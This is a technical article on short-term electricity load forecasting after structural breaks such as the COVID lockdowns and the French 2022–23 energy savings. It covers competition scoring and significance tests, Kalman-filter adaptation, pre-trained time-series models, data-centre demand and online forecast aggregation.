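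A skill score also depends on the organisers' choice of benchmark. The GEFCom2014 organisers used the previous year's load. In the post-COVID competition, that benchmark would have repeated the load from January and February 2020, just before the lockdown. Ziel observed that peak-hour load in early 2021 was still below that of earlier years, so the benchmark would probably have been easier to beat, raising every team's skill score without any change in its forecasts.

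### Why recent data becomes harder to beat after a break

Suppose a lockdown cuts load by 100 MW overnight and load stays at the new level. A model fitted to earlier years that uses only the calendar and temperature will forecast about 100 MW too high every day until someone refits it. The persistence forecast has the same error for at most a week, because by then it can copy a weekday, a Saturday and a Sunday from after the change.

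The winners' paper shows how much difference this makes with real data. De Vilmarest and Goude trained four models on load up to 1 January 2020 and left them unchanged. One was an autoregressive model, which predicts load only from earlier load, and the other three also used the calendar and the weather. All four had a correction based on the errors of the latest 24 hours. The table gives their MAEs in MW for the two months before the lockdown and for the competition period a year later.

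| Model | January–February 2020 | 18 January–16 February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (past load only) | 27.0 | 14.6 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 |
| Generalised additive model (smooth curves for each input) | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 |

The two periods differ in difficulty, so the models are best compared within each column. The autoregressive model was the worst of the four before the break and the best after it. If it had been the benchmark, the linear regression would have had a skill of 26% in early 2020 and −56% a year later. All three models that used the weather also did worse than the organisers' persistence forecast, which had an error of 15.52 MW.

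The correction from recent errors also helped more in the competition period. It reduced the neural network's MAE by 57%, compared with about 3% (from 21.2 to 20.6 MW) in the stable months.

A low skill score after a structural break may reflect a strong benchmark, so it is risky to compare skill scores from before and after a break. If a model's skill against persistence falls from 25% to 5%, an analyst also needs to look at the errors in megawatts to tell whether the model got worse.

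### Filling the gaps with the benchmark

Teams could miss up to five of the 30 days, and the organisers filled each gap with the benchmark forecast. Six missed days meant elimination. This kept the evaluation period identical for every team, but it also pulled each incomplete entry towards the benchmark. A team that missed *k* days got

((30 − *k*) × its own MAE + *k* × the benchmark's MAE on the missed days) / 30.

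Using the benchmark's error for a missed day penalizes a strong team. The fourth-placed team missed one day and still finished 0.04 MW ahead of the fifth. If the benchmark's error that day was typical, the fourth-placed team's own 29 forecasts had an average error of about 12.17 MW, compared with its final score of 12.28 MW.

Weak teams gained from missing days because the benchmark's forecasts replaced theirs. The nineteenth-placed team missed five days and finished with a score of 21.44 MW, but by the same reasoning its own forecasts averaged about 22.6 MW. The tenth-placed team beat the benchmark by 0.14 MW, and its average included the benchmark's forecasts for three days.

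The rule gave no team a hidden advantage, since the benchmark formula was public and a team in trouble could have submitted the same numbers itself. But the organisers had not expected the benchmark to do so well, and they advise future organisers to be especially careful with missing entries. If a top team had skipped a difficult day on which the benchmark happened to do well, its ranking would have been hard to justify.

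### Resampling the month

Farrokhabadi and colleagues wanted to know how much of the ranking was down to the particular 30 days. They had no second month to check, so they used a block bootstrap, which builds artificial months out of the real one:

1. Cut the 30 days into blocks of 24 hours.
2. Draw blocks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are enough for a new month. Some days will appear twice or more and others not at all.
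3. Calculate each team's skill score on the new month, with the team and the benchmark facing the same days.
4. Repeat this 500 times and look at the spread of each team's scores.

If one team's scores lie well above another's across the 500 artificial months, the gap probably doesn't depend on a few lucky days.

The method draws blocks of hours because errors in neighbouring hours are similar. Drawing the 720 hours one by one would treat each hour as independent evidence. In the extreme case where a team's error is the same in all 24 hours of a day, the month contains only 30 independent values, and drawing single hours would understate the uncertainty by a factor of √24, or nearly 5. Real errors fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

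One-day bootstrap blocks keep the pattern within a day but treat each day as unrelated to the next. Load forecast errors often persist for several days, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the bootstrap estimate.

The organisers resampled skill scores because this separates teams better than resampling MAEs. A sudden cold spell raises every team's error, so all the MAEs go up in a resampled month that includes it twice. It also raises the benchmark's error, so dividing by that error removes part of the shared variation.

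Farrokhabadi and colleagues could distinguish the skill of the top nine teams from zero. The first five teams were clearly better than the next four, and the winners were clearly better than the teams in second and third place. Within the two groups, the order was mostly unclear.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The second check, the Diebold–Mariano test, compares two forecasters at a time. For each hour, subtract the second team's absolute error from the first team's to get a difference *d*. If the two teams are equally accurate in the long run, *d* averages zero. The test statistic is

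average of *d* / standard error of that average,

where the standard error has to allow for the similarity of neighbouring hours. Values beyond about ±2 would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the teams were equally good, and the usual convention is to treat those as significant.

Suppose, for illustration, that the daily average of *d* has a standard deviation of 2.5 MW and that the days are independent. The standard error over 30 days would be 2.5/√30, or 0.46 MW. The gap of 1.0 MW between first and second place would be 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant. Detecting a gap of 0.5 MW would take 96 days, and detecting the gap of 0.04 MW between second and third would take about 39 years.

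The organisers' test separated the winners from every other team in the top ten, but did not reliably separate the other teams from each other. Farrokhabadi and colleagues think the test was probably conservative, meaning it tended to miss real differences, because the errors were persistent and the period was short. The test can also find differences that aren't real if the estimated standard error misses some of that persistence.

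They also ran a test that compares several forecasts at once, at the 5% level. It grouped ranks 2 to 5 together, and ranks 6 to 10 with the benchmark. This conflicts with the bootstrap, which had ranks 6 to 9 ahead of the benchmark. So five teams clearly beat the benchmark, and four more probably did, by 10% or less.

The organisers describe the teams within each group as having equal predictive ability, which is too strong. The test found no difference between them over 30 days, but it would usually miss a small one. It can also show differences that aren't real, because ten teams and a benchmark make 55 pairs, and about three of those would look different at the 5% level even if all were equally good.

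### Was there a tie for first place?

Ziel writes in a footnote to his paper that the organisers' test found no significant difference between the top three, but the organisers' own paper separates the winners from second and third place on both the bootstrap and the Diebold–Mariano test.

Ziel was probably reporting an earlier analysis. The journal received Ziel's paper on 29 September 2021 and the organisers' paper on 5 October, and the organisers revised theirs twice, the second time in February 2022. The organisers' paper should carry more weight because it sets out their method and results. On that basis, the winners were ahead, and Ziel was right that second and third place can't be told apart.

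The rules defined a tie as a statistically insignificant difference in MAE and let the organisers award joint places. Second place still received $3,500 and third place $1,500, although their MAEs differed by 0.04 MW, or about 0.004% of the city's load. Farrokhabadi and colleagues suggest that future competitions could build joint rankings into their design.

### How much can happen in thirty days

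Each day makes up a thirtieth of the final score. If the second-placed team had missed by 30 MW instead of 10 MW on one day, its MAE would have risen by 0.67 MW and it would have finished fifth. In an actual case, one team had an error in its first three submissions and came sixteenth. It would have come eighth if the organisers had ignored those three days for every team.

The data covered one winter month in one city, with only four Saturdays and four Sundays. Neither test can correct for that. Resampling the same 30 days shows how the ranking depends on which days are included, but not how the methods would rank in July or on a network with more air conditioning. The organisers note that the winning methods might not do well elsewhere and propose a similar competition with data from around the world.

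A ranking also reflects the judgement of the people who run the models. De Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their procedure during the month. They later calculated that staying with their original procedure would have lowered their MAE from 10.84 MW to 10.51 MW. That difference is eight times the gap between second and third place.

A longer evaluation would have separated close rivals better, but the organisers kept it short to limit the work for everyone involved.

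### Rankings under different error measures

The BigDEAL Challenge of 2022 shows how changing the error measure can affect a ranking. In the final, teams forecast daily peaks for three local US electricity distributors over six rounds that together covered 2018. The same entries were scored on three measures, which Heidrich, Hertel and colleagues (2024) define in *Using conditional Invertible Neural Networks to perform mid-term peak load forecasting*.

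The magnitude track used the average percentage error in the size of the daily peak. The timing track used the number of hours between the forecast peak and the real one. The penalty was 1 point for an error of one hour, twice the number of hours for errors of two to four hours, and 10 points for anything longer. For the shape track, the organisers divided each day's load by that day's peak, did the same with the forecast, and added up the differences over the five hours around the real peak.

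| Team | Magnitude | Timing | Shape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amperon | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| KIT-IAI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Overfitters | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| peaky-finders | 3 | below 5 | below 5 | 4 |
| X-Mines | below 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Heidrich and colleagues' team, KIT-IAI, won two tracks and came fifth in the other. Much of this difference is explained by how the tracks define error. A forecast that is 3% too low in every hour has a magnitude error of 3%, but it can still get the timing of the peak exactly right. Its shape can also be perfect, because dividing by the peak removes the bias. Heidrich and colleagues found that their neural network tended to underestimate load for two of the three distributors, and they concede that it struggled with magnitude.

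Donaldson, Browell and Gilbert report in *Predicting the magnitude and timing of peak electricity demand* that their team, peaky-finders, came third for magnitude but fell below the organisers' benchmark for shape. The benchmark, a regression model, was hard to beat. Only four of the 13 teams in the final table beat it on all three tracks, according to Hong and Shukla's *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Final Leaderboard* (2022).

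Donaldson and colleagues also tested the effect of concentrating on one goal by making a regression model focus more on the hours around the daily peak. Its average magnitude error barely improved, from 5.31% to 5.29%, while its timing score got worse, from 1.54 to 1.81 points a day. In the second round, they dropped a step from their method without checking it against the official timing and shape measures. Keeping it would have improved their timing score by about 7%.

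The way organisers combine results also affects the final ranking. In BigDEAL they ranked the teams in each round and counted each team's best five rounds out of six. A hurricane hit the area in September 2018 and cut load for several days, and in that round the peaky-finders' magnitude error was 7.8%, against 3.5% in the previous one. If the organisers had simply averaged the errors, those few days could have decided the result. Using ranks limits the effect of one bad round, but it ignores the size of each win, so a team gets the same credit for a narrow win as for a large one.

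A distributor worried about overloading its equipment needs to know the size of the peak and would have done best with Amperon's forecasts. KIT-IAI's forecasts were better for a distributor that needs to know the peak's timing to discharge a battery at the right hour.

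## How forecasting models failed and recovered in the COVID lockdowns

By the time the post-COVID competition began, every team had ten months of data on the new conditions. Forecasting was harder in the weeks right after the break, when there was almost no new data to learn from. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured how badly an ordinary load model did from March 2020 and tested ways to correct it with a few days of new data. Two of them then won the competition with a further developed version of the same method.

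### An ordinary model in March 2020

The model was a generalised additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each input. Électricité de France (EDF), the country's main electricity supplier, uses this type of model as its primary forecasting tool. Obst and colleagues, who were employed by EDF, built a separate version for each half-hour of the day. Its inputs were the type of day, the time of year, a long-run trend, current and smoothed temperatures, and the load one day and one week earlier.

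The model was trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and scored on three later periods: the six and a half months before the lockdown, the month from 16 March 2020, and the seven and a half weeks after that. Demand had already changed on 16 March, although the lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March.

The scores come from an ex post test, which used actual temperatures instead of forecasts. The model also used the load from exactly 24 hours earlier, which a forecaster with a morning deadline would not yet have when predicting the following afternoon. Both choices make the errors smaller than they would have been in a control room, but they apply to all the models that use these inputs.

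The average percentage error was 1.39% before the lockdown, 4.83% in its first month and 3.12% afterwards. Over the same periods, the root mean squared error rose from 1,085 MW to 2,961 MW, then fell to 1,753 MW. In the first month the percentage error rose 3.5-fold, more than the 2.7-fold rise in root mean squared error, partly because load had fallen. Human forecasters had to correct the model's output.

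Week after week the model predicted too much demand, because the weekday patterns it had learned no longer held. With offices and shops closed, the daily load curve in both France and Italy moved towards the shape of a normal Saturday. The model used a separate coefficient for each day of the week to relate that day's load to the previous day's. Load normally rises steeply from Sunday to Monday as businesses open, so on lockdown Mondays the model predicted a rise that didn't happen.

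Obst and colleagues saw this in the coefficients when they adjusted the model to lockdown data. Their example is the version for 8:00 to 8:30 in the evening. The coefficients on the previous day's load fell for working days, most of all for Monday. Saturday's rose because load no longer dropped much from Friday to Saturday. The coefficient on the load a week earlier also fell, because demand was still declining from one week to the next.

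Including recent load as an input therefore wasn't enough. The inputs reflected the lower load within a day, but the model still forecast from them using relationships from 2012 to 2019. Adding a standard time-series model of the recent errors (an ARIMA model) only reduced the first month's error from 4.83% to 4.28%.

### Letting the learned effects drift

Refitting the whole model on lockdown data was out of the question, since a model needs at least a year of data to learn the seasons. Obst and colleagues kept what the model had learned and adjusted how much each part of it counted:

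1. Fit the additive model on the old data and freeze its curves. For any given day, each curve then supplies one number, such as the effect of that day's temperature.
2. Put a multiplier in front of each effect and add a general level. This leaves about ten numbers to track for each half-hour, far fewer than the coefficients that define the curves.
3. After each new observation, move the multipliers in the direction that would have reduced the latest miss.

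A Kalman filter, a method from 1960, does the third step. It assumes that two equations describe the data:

load on day *t* = *θ*ₜ · *f*(*x*ₜ) + *ε*ₜ

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *η*ₜ

Here *f*(*x*ₜ) is the list of frozen effects on day *t*, *θ*ₜ is the list of multipliers, and the dot means multiplying each effect by its multiplier and adding the results. The variance *σ*² of the random term *ε* represents the ordinary noise in a day's load, and the variance *Q* of the random term *η* represents how far the multipliers can move from one day to the next.

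After each day the filter updates its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual load − forecast load).

The gain depends on the uncertainty in the current estimate relative to the noise. A large *σ*² lowers the gain because a forecast error is then probably noise, while a large *Q* raises it because the multipliers have probably moved since the last update.

The simplest case is a filter that tracks only the level of load, with the noise variance and the initial uncertainty both set to 1. If *Q* is zero, the filter treats the level as constant, and its estimate is close to a plain average of every day so far. After 3,000 days, about the length of the French record, the gain is 1/3,001, so a forecast error of 3,000 MW moves the estimate by about 1 MW. This is why a Kalman filter with *Q* = 0 hardly helped in the French test, where its error in the first month was 4.81%, against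 4.83% with no adaptation.

If the forecaster adds 1 to the variance on the day of the lockdown only, the gain rises to 1/2, then falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The filter in effect starts a new average from the break. If load drops to a new level and stays there, half the error remains after one day, a fifth after four days and a tenth after nine.

A more general filter lets the multipliers drift a little every day, with a separate value of *Q* for each one. Obst and colleagues searched for the values that best explained the training data. Trying every combination on their grid would have taken about 800 trillion calculations, so they changed one value at a time and kept the best change, which took fewer than 10,000 calculations. The training data ended in August 2019, so the chosen values set a speed of adaptation suited to calm years.

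### Results of the French test

The table gives average percentage errors for each method.

| Method | 1 Sep 2019–15 Mar 2020 | 16 Mar–15 Apr 2020 | 16 Apr–7 Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past load only (ARIMA) | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Additive model, no adaptation | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, fixed multipliers (*Q* = 0) | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Forgetting factor | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
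| Kalman filter, drifting multipliers | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Fixed multipliers, variance jump at the break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Drifting multipliers, variance jump at the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian change added | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Italian change added, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |

The forgetting factor is a simpler relative of the Kalman filter. Every day it refits the multipliers by least squares, giving older data exponentially less weight. It has one setting, the rate of forgetting, which Obst and colleagues chose using the last year of training data.

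Fine-tuning changes the curves themselves. It starts from the coefficients learned before the lockdown and takes 50 to 100 small steps towards a better fit with the new data, stopping long before the few new observations could erase everything learned from the earlier data.

The forgetting factor removed about a fifth of the first month's error, and the drifting filter removed about a quarter. Adding the variance jump raised the reduction to over 40%, and fine-tuning did about as well. No single model regained its pre-lockdown accuracy, even in the later period. Obst and colleagues name the drifting filter with the jump as the best method in both lockdown periods, though the filter with fixed multipliers and a jump had a slightly lower percentage error in the later one (1.59% versus 1.62%).

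A person supplied the date of the break to the methods with a jump, and the fine-tuned model was also added to the comparison only at the lockdown. This was reasonable in March 2020, since the government had announced the date and nobody doubted that demand would change. But the drop from 3.66% without the jump to 2.73% with it is partly due to knowing the date. When customers change their habits without an announcement, a forecaster has to detect the break first, and by then some of the days with the largest errors have passed.

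### Transferring Italy's lockdown to France

All these methods need at least a few days of lockdown data, so on the first day they are nearly as wrong as the original model. Italy's national lockdown began on 9 March, a week before French demand changed. Obst and colleagues built a similar model of Italian load, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied those changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French coefficients.

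On 16 and 17 March, this model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unadapted French model and 2,674 MW for the drifting filter with a variance jump. Its error was about a third lower than the unadapted model's before the French data could have contributed much. However, the comparison covers only two days, and most of the 96 half-hourly errors had the same sign.

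The benefit faded because the method kept applying changes from Italy, where demand recovered faster than in France. Its error over the first month was 4.11%, still lower than with no adaptation, but in the later period it was 6.09%, almost double that of the unadapted model. Combining the Italian change with fine-tuning on French data avoided this problem, but over the first month the error was almost the same as with fine-tuning alone (1,912 MW against 1,917 MW).

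Experience from elsewhere is useful in the first days of a structural break, but a forecaster should replace it with local data as soon as there is any. That experience has to come from a similar place that has already gone through the same break, and Italian forecasters had no such place.

### The winning competition models, one by one

The winners of the 2021 competition, de Vilmarest and Goude, applied the same approach to four kinds of model. For the neural network, they froze everything except the last layer and used the filter to adjust that layer.

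Without adaptation, the autoregressive model went from the worst of the four before the lockdown to the best in the competition month, when its mean absolute error was 14.6 MW, compared with 22.7 MW for the additive model. Only the rankings, not the errors, can be compared across the two periods.

The next table gives each model's MAE in megawatts over the competition's 30 days under different kinds of adaptation. All the figures include a correction based on the errors of the latest 24 hours.

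| Adaptation | Autoregressive | Linear | Additive | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Fixed multipliers | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Fixed multipliers, jump in March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Drifting multipliers | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Drifting multipliers, jump in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Same large drift for every multiplier | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
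| Variances learned as well (VIKING) | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The gains were largest for the models that use weather and calendar data. The best filter setting cut the linear model's error from 22.8 to 11.2 MW and the additive model's from 22.7 to 12.4 MW. The autoregressive model barely improved, because its input, yesterday's load, already contained most of the information the filter could add. De Vilmarest and Goude argue that adaptation combines a learned response to temperature with the quick reaction of a model that follows recent load.

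Adaptation could also make forecasts much worse. A jump in March 2020 followed by fixed multipliers more than doubled the neural network's error, to 35.4 MW, and was the worst choice for three of the four models. In France, the same method gave the lowest percentage error in the second lockdown period. The difference is probably due to the time since the jump, because a filter with fixed multipliers gives every later day equal weight. That works well two months after a break, but by January 2021 the unusual weeks of the previous spring counted as much as the latest weeks of winter. A model has to adapt twice to a temporary shock, once when it arrives and again as it fades.

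The winners also retrained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on all the available data every day. Its MAE was 15.0 MW, about a third higher than the best linear model's. Even with daily retraining, a week of new data has little effect on a model that also learns from nearly four years of old data, unless the new data gets more weight.

Some of the best results in the table involve hindsight. The linear and additive models had their lowest errors when every multiplier had the same large drift, but de Vilmarest and Goude set the size of that drift using 2020 data. They note that it was not the best setting on the data before the competition, so a forecaster going by past performance might well have chosen another. With the large drift, the linear model alone would have beaten the second-placed team, with an error of 11.2 MW against 11.85 MW. The VIKING results come from a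 version that de Vilmarest and Goude improved after the competition.

The ranking didn't reverse everywhere either. In France, the model based only on past load remained less accurate than the unadapted additive model throughout the lockdown, with an error of 5.44% against 4.83% in the first month and 5.59% against 3.12% later. Its root mean squared error hardly changed across the break, from 3,341 MW to 3,248 MW, so it was robust to the lockdown. But it had been so much less accurate beforehand that the additive model still beat it even after getting much worse. How far a simple model rises in the ranking after a break depends on how much the better model had been gaining from its extra inputs.

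### Fast reaction and stability

A filter that reacts quickly to a real change also reacts quickly to noise. Suppose load normally varies by about 500 MW around a constant level, and a lockdown then cuts that level by 5,000 MW. A filter with a constant gain of 0.1 corrects a tenth of each day's miss, so after a week its estimate is still about 2,400 MW too high. With a gain of 0.5, the estimate is only about 40 MW too high by then.

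The faster filter is less accurate on normal days because it shifts its estimate in response to random ups and downs. Its typical error in calm conditions is 577 MW, compared with 513 MW for the slower one. If a break comes once in ten years, this 12% larger error makes the faster filter a poor choice for everyday use, but it is a good choice after a break, when the level may keep moving for months.

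The French results don't show this drawback directly. Before the lockdown, both the forgetting factor and the drifting filter were slightly more accurate than the fixed model, with errors of 1.26% against 1.39%, because demand also drifts in normal times. But their settings were modest and tuned to calm data, and they didn't remove most of the error in the first month of lockdown.

A variance jump avoids the trade-off by making the filter react fast only after the break, but someone has to know the date. VIKING is designed to work without the date. It treats the variances *σ*² and *Q* as unknown quantities that drift over time and re-estimates them along with the multipliers, so the filter can speed up when errors grow and slow down when they shrink again. In the competition month, its errors were within 0.3 MW of those from the best setting for each model, a good result for a method that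 had no break date. It still has settings that control how quickly the variances can change.

Forecasters also have to decide which past data to use when choosing how fast the filters adapt. De Vilmarest and Goude concluded afterwards that the month before the competition would have been a good choice. The daily changes that made their forecasts less accurate relied on shorter periods, such as a model's record on recent Mondays. Adjusting models by hand involves the same trade-off as using filters, and people can overreact too.

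Farrokhabadi and colleagues caution that the competition entries had months of post-break data, so the French study is better evidence for what happens at the start of a break. In that study, even the best single model had about twice its normal percentage error for a month.

### The French energy savings of 2022–23

France soon provided another test for forecasting models. Electricity prices there reached a record in the summer of 2022, after maintenance problems closed many nuclear plants and Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies. The government asked people to reduce their energy use by 10% over two years.

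In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) fitted an additive model of temperature and season to 2014–2017 data and measured how far later demand departed from it. The two most important sudden changes they found between 2018 and early 2023 were on 15 March 2020 and 10 October 2022. From the October date to 1 March 2023, demand was 10.6% below what the model predicted from temperature and season. The fall was comparable with that of the first lockdown but lasted for months. It built up over about five weeks from early September, so no single day would have been an obvious place to put a variance jump.

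The table gives average percentage errors for September 2022 to February 2023. The second column is for models that also used a measure of how many people were at work, derived from mobile phone network data.

| Method | Standard inputs | With mobile phone data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's load | 5.5% | – |
| Additive model, no adaptation | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Kalman filter, fixed multipliers | 3.1% | 2.5% |
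| Kalman filter, drifting multipliers | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| VIKING | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Adaptation again removed almost half of the error, this time without the forecaster having to specify a date. The phone data improved every model in the table, but the unadapted one only slightly. Knowing that fewer people are in the office doesn't correct a model whose forecasts are too high overall because households and firms are using less electricity. Adaptation and phone data are partly substitutes, since a filter that follows recent load already captures some of the information in the phone data.

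In a later paper, *Forecasting time series with constraints*, a partly different team, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), used a more suitable way to choose how fast their model adapts. They tuned it on April and May 2020, the first lockdown, because that was the period most similar to the one they wanted to forecast. The model lets each effect change smoothly over time, and its error over the 2022–23 winter was 1.5%, against 1.8% for VIKING. A version without the updates had an error of 3.0% and kept overestimating demand. The test doesn't show how much the choice of tuning period contributed, because the methods also differed in other ways.

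The same team reran the 2021 competition and got an MAE of 9.9 MW, better than the winners' 10.84 MW. This is weaker evidence than a live entry, because the outcomes had been public for years and the team could have learned which ideas suited the test.

The savings lasted into the following year, and models that had not adapted kept performing poorly. In Keisler and Brégère (2024), *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting*, an additive model trained on data from 2018 to 2022, excluding the lockdowns, had an error of 7.43% between January 2023 and May 2024. It used only the weather and the calendar, so its inputs did not reflect the drop in consumption. A Kalman filter, updated daily with data two days old, reduced the error to 2.02%. The French grid operator's own published forecast, whose method is not public, had an error of 2.32%.

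In the same test, adaptation also reversed the ranking of two neural networks. The one with the higher error before adaptation (3.50% against 2.99%) had the lower error after it (1.85% against 1.95%). A forecaster who chose between them by unadapted error and then added a filter would have ended up with the less accurate network, so it is safer to compare models in the form in which they will run.

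Daily updating also improves forecasts outside national emergencies. In *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*, Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron (2026) corrected the grid operators' official day-ahead forecasts for Germany, Poland and New England. They used regressions on recent load, past forecasts and temperature, which they re-estimated daily on the latest 52 weeks. Over the five years to the end of 2025, a small version with 13 inputs reduced the MAE by 26% in Germany, 30% in Poland and 58% in New England. A larger version, which selected its inputs from a list of 175, reduced it by 31%, 32% and 68%. The official forecasts had a persistent bias, and a simple model can remove much of such a bias by using recent errors. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from re-estimating and how much from the extra inputs.

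### Pre-trained models

Since about 2024, forecasters have also been able to use large neural networks trained in advance on huge collections of time series from many fields. These models can forecast a new series without being fitted to it, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. They do this by continuing a stretch of recent data, called the context. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (Drobac, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models can adapt only through that context or through further training.

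Pre-trained models in principle suit the weeks after a break, when local data are scarce. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), Chronos-2, a pre-trained model from Amazon, beat a simple baseline with only one week of context. Its MAE was 26.8% lower than that of a neural network trained on one year of local data, but the same kind of network trained on the full history beat both. A long history helps as long as it still describes the present, which it may not after a break.

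Other comparisons from 2026 disagree about how good these models are:

- In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026), Chronos-2 was consistently the best of eight models for day-ahead load. When the inputs such as weather forecasts became very unreliable, a conventional network called TimesNet held up better.
- *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) found Chronos-2 very accurate from a few hours up to a day ahead, but weak on rare events and at longer horizons, where models trained on the local data beat it.
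- *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports zero-shot errors from 7.7% to over 14% across load, wind and solar power, and considers them far too high for running a grid.
- Drobac and colleagues found that their own method, a small linear model with a Kalman filter, beat pre-trained models, other neural networks and additive models on French national load.

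The weakness on rare events matters most here because lockdowns are among the rarest events in load data. A model that is excellent on an average day might still be the wrong one to rely on in the first week of a break. Testing that week separately, as the French study did, would show whether it is.

Pre-trained models also make old test periods less trustworthy. A standard test uses 2014 electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. According to *t0* (2026), which introduces another pre-trained model, the Victoria series appears twice in a public data collection that many such models train on. When the *t0* developers repeated the test on 2024 data, every model's error was 2 to 2.6 times as large. Some of the increase may be because the models had trained on the 2014 data, and some because 2024 was harder to forecast.

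### Demand from data centres

The growth of data centres, much of it for AI, is a slower structural break than the lockdowns. It changes how fast demand grows and how demand responds to the weather. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) puts the data-centre load on Dominion Energy's network at about 5 GW, or 15–20% of the total, and reports that it depends relatively little on temperature outside the summer months. A model fitted when homes and offices made up more of the demand will increasingly misjudge the percentage that a cold day adds to load.

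This is manageable for day-ahead forecasts, because a Kalman filter with drifting multipliers suits slow change and can be corrected with each day's load. Planners deciding on new power lines and power stations need forecasts for 2030 or later, so no such correction arrives in time.

Forecasts of data-centre capacity have changed a lot without any outcomes to learn from. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) shows three forecasts of US capacity through 2030 that the consultancy McKinsey made in March, September and December 2024, each higher than the one before. The paper attributes the difficulty of forecasting to factors outside ordinary load models, such as new AI models and chips, competition between AI companies, supply bottlenecks and policy. It also warns of double counting, since the same large project can appear in several regions' plans or in more than one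 queue for a grid connection.

Planners can also revise forecasts down by changing what they count. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, applied stricter rules to proposed projects and lowered its forecast of near-term peak demand through 2032, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). The California Energy Commission scales down the requests that utilities report, based on how likely each project is to go ahead, how heavily it will use its connection and how quickly it will reach full power. Both adjustments depend on judgements about companies' plans, which planners won't be able to check for years.

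## Combining forecasts when conditions change

In the first month of the French lockdown, the best single adaptive model still had about twice its normal percentage error. Obst and colleagues reduced the error further by taking a weighted average of twelve models' forecasts and updating the weights as load data came in. Most of the improvement depended on including the least accurate of the twelve models.

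### Why an average can beat its members

Suppose load turns out to be 1,000 MW. One model forecast 1,006 MW, an error of +6 MW, and another forecast 996 MW, an error of −4 MW. The average of the two forecasts is 1,001 MW, an error of only +1 MW, because the individual errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel.

Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, a study of forecasts at the French weather service Météo-France, use an identity that shows where the gain comes from:

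squared error of the combination = average squared error of its members − average squared distance of the members from the combination.

Both averages use the combination's weights. In the example, the members' average squared error is 26 and their average squared distance from 1,001 MW is 25, so the combination's squared error is 1. Because the distance term can't be negative, a combination is never worse than its average member on squared error, but it can easily be worse than its best member. If the two errors had been +6 and +4, the average would have had an error of +5, and the second model alone would have done better.

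Most combinations use non-negative weights that add up to one, so the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest member forecasts. When every member is too high, the combination is too high, and no choice of such weights can bring it closer to the outcome than the best member.

A structural break tends to put all the models in this position at once. If a lockdown cuts load by 100 MW, the same two models' errors become +106 and +96 MW, and their average forecast is off by 101 MW. The models' squared errors average 10,226, and averaging their forecasts lowers this by only 25, because they disagree no more than before. People who forecast AI progress by extending the same trend have the same problem, and averaging their judgements won't remove an error they share.

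A forecaster preparing for a structural break needs models that will err in different directions after it. Accuracy in normal times is a poor guide to which models will do so.

### How the weights change

Equal weights are the simplest choice. Online aggregation instead updates the weights from the models' results, in a daily cycle:

1. Each component model issues its forecast.
2. The forecaster publishes the weighted average.
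3. The actual load arrives, and each model gets a loss, such as its absolute error.
4. The weights shift towards the models with the better record, ready for the next day.

Algorithms differ in the last step. The French study and the winners of the 2021 competition both used ML-Poly, which Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, proposed. It sets the weight of model *k* to

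*η*ₖ × max(*R*ₖ, 0) / (the sum of the same product over all models).

*R*ₖ is a running total for model *k*. Each day the algorithm adds the weighted average loss of all the models minus the loss of model *k*, so *R*ₖ is positive for a model that has done better than the mixture. The learning rate, *η*ₖ, equals 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the squares of those daily differences). It gives less weight to a model whose results have varied widely around the mixture's. The algorithm calculates *η*ₖ from past results, so the forecaster has no setting to tune.

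Suppose the weighted average loss totals 100 so far, and models A, B and C have total losses of 90, 95 and 130. Their records are +10, +5 and −30. If the learning rates are equal, A gets two-thirds of the weight, B one-third and C none.

Ziel, who came third, used a version of Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA), which Olivier Wintenberger introduced in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (2014). BOA subtracts a penalty for erratic results from each model's record, then applies an exponential function instead of max(*R*ₖ, 0). A model with a bad record therefore keeps a tiny positive weight, where ML-Poly would give it zero.

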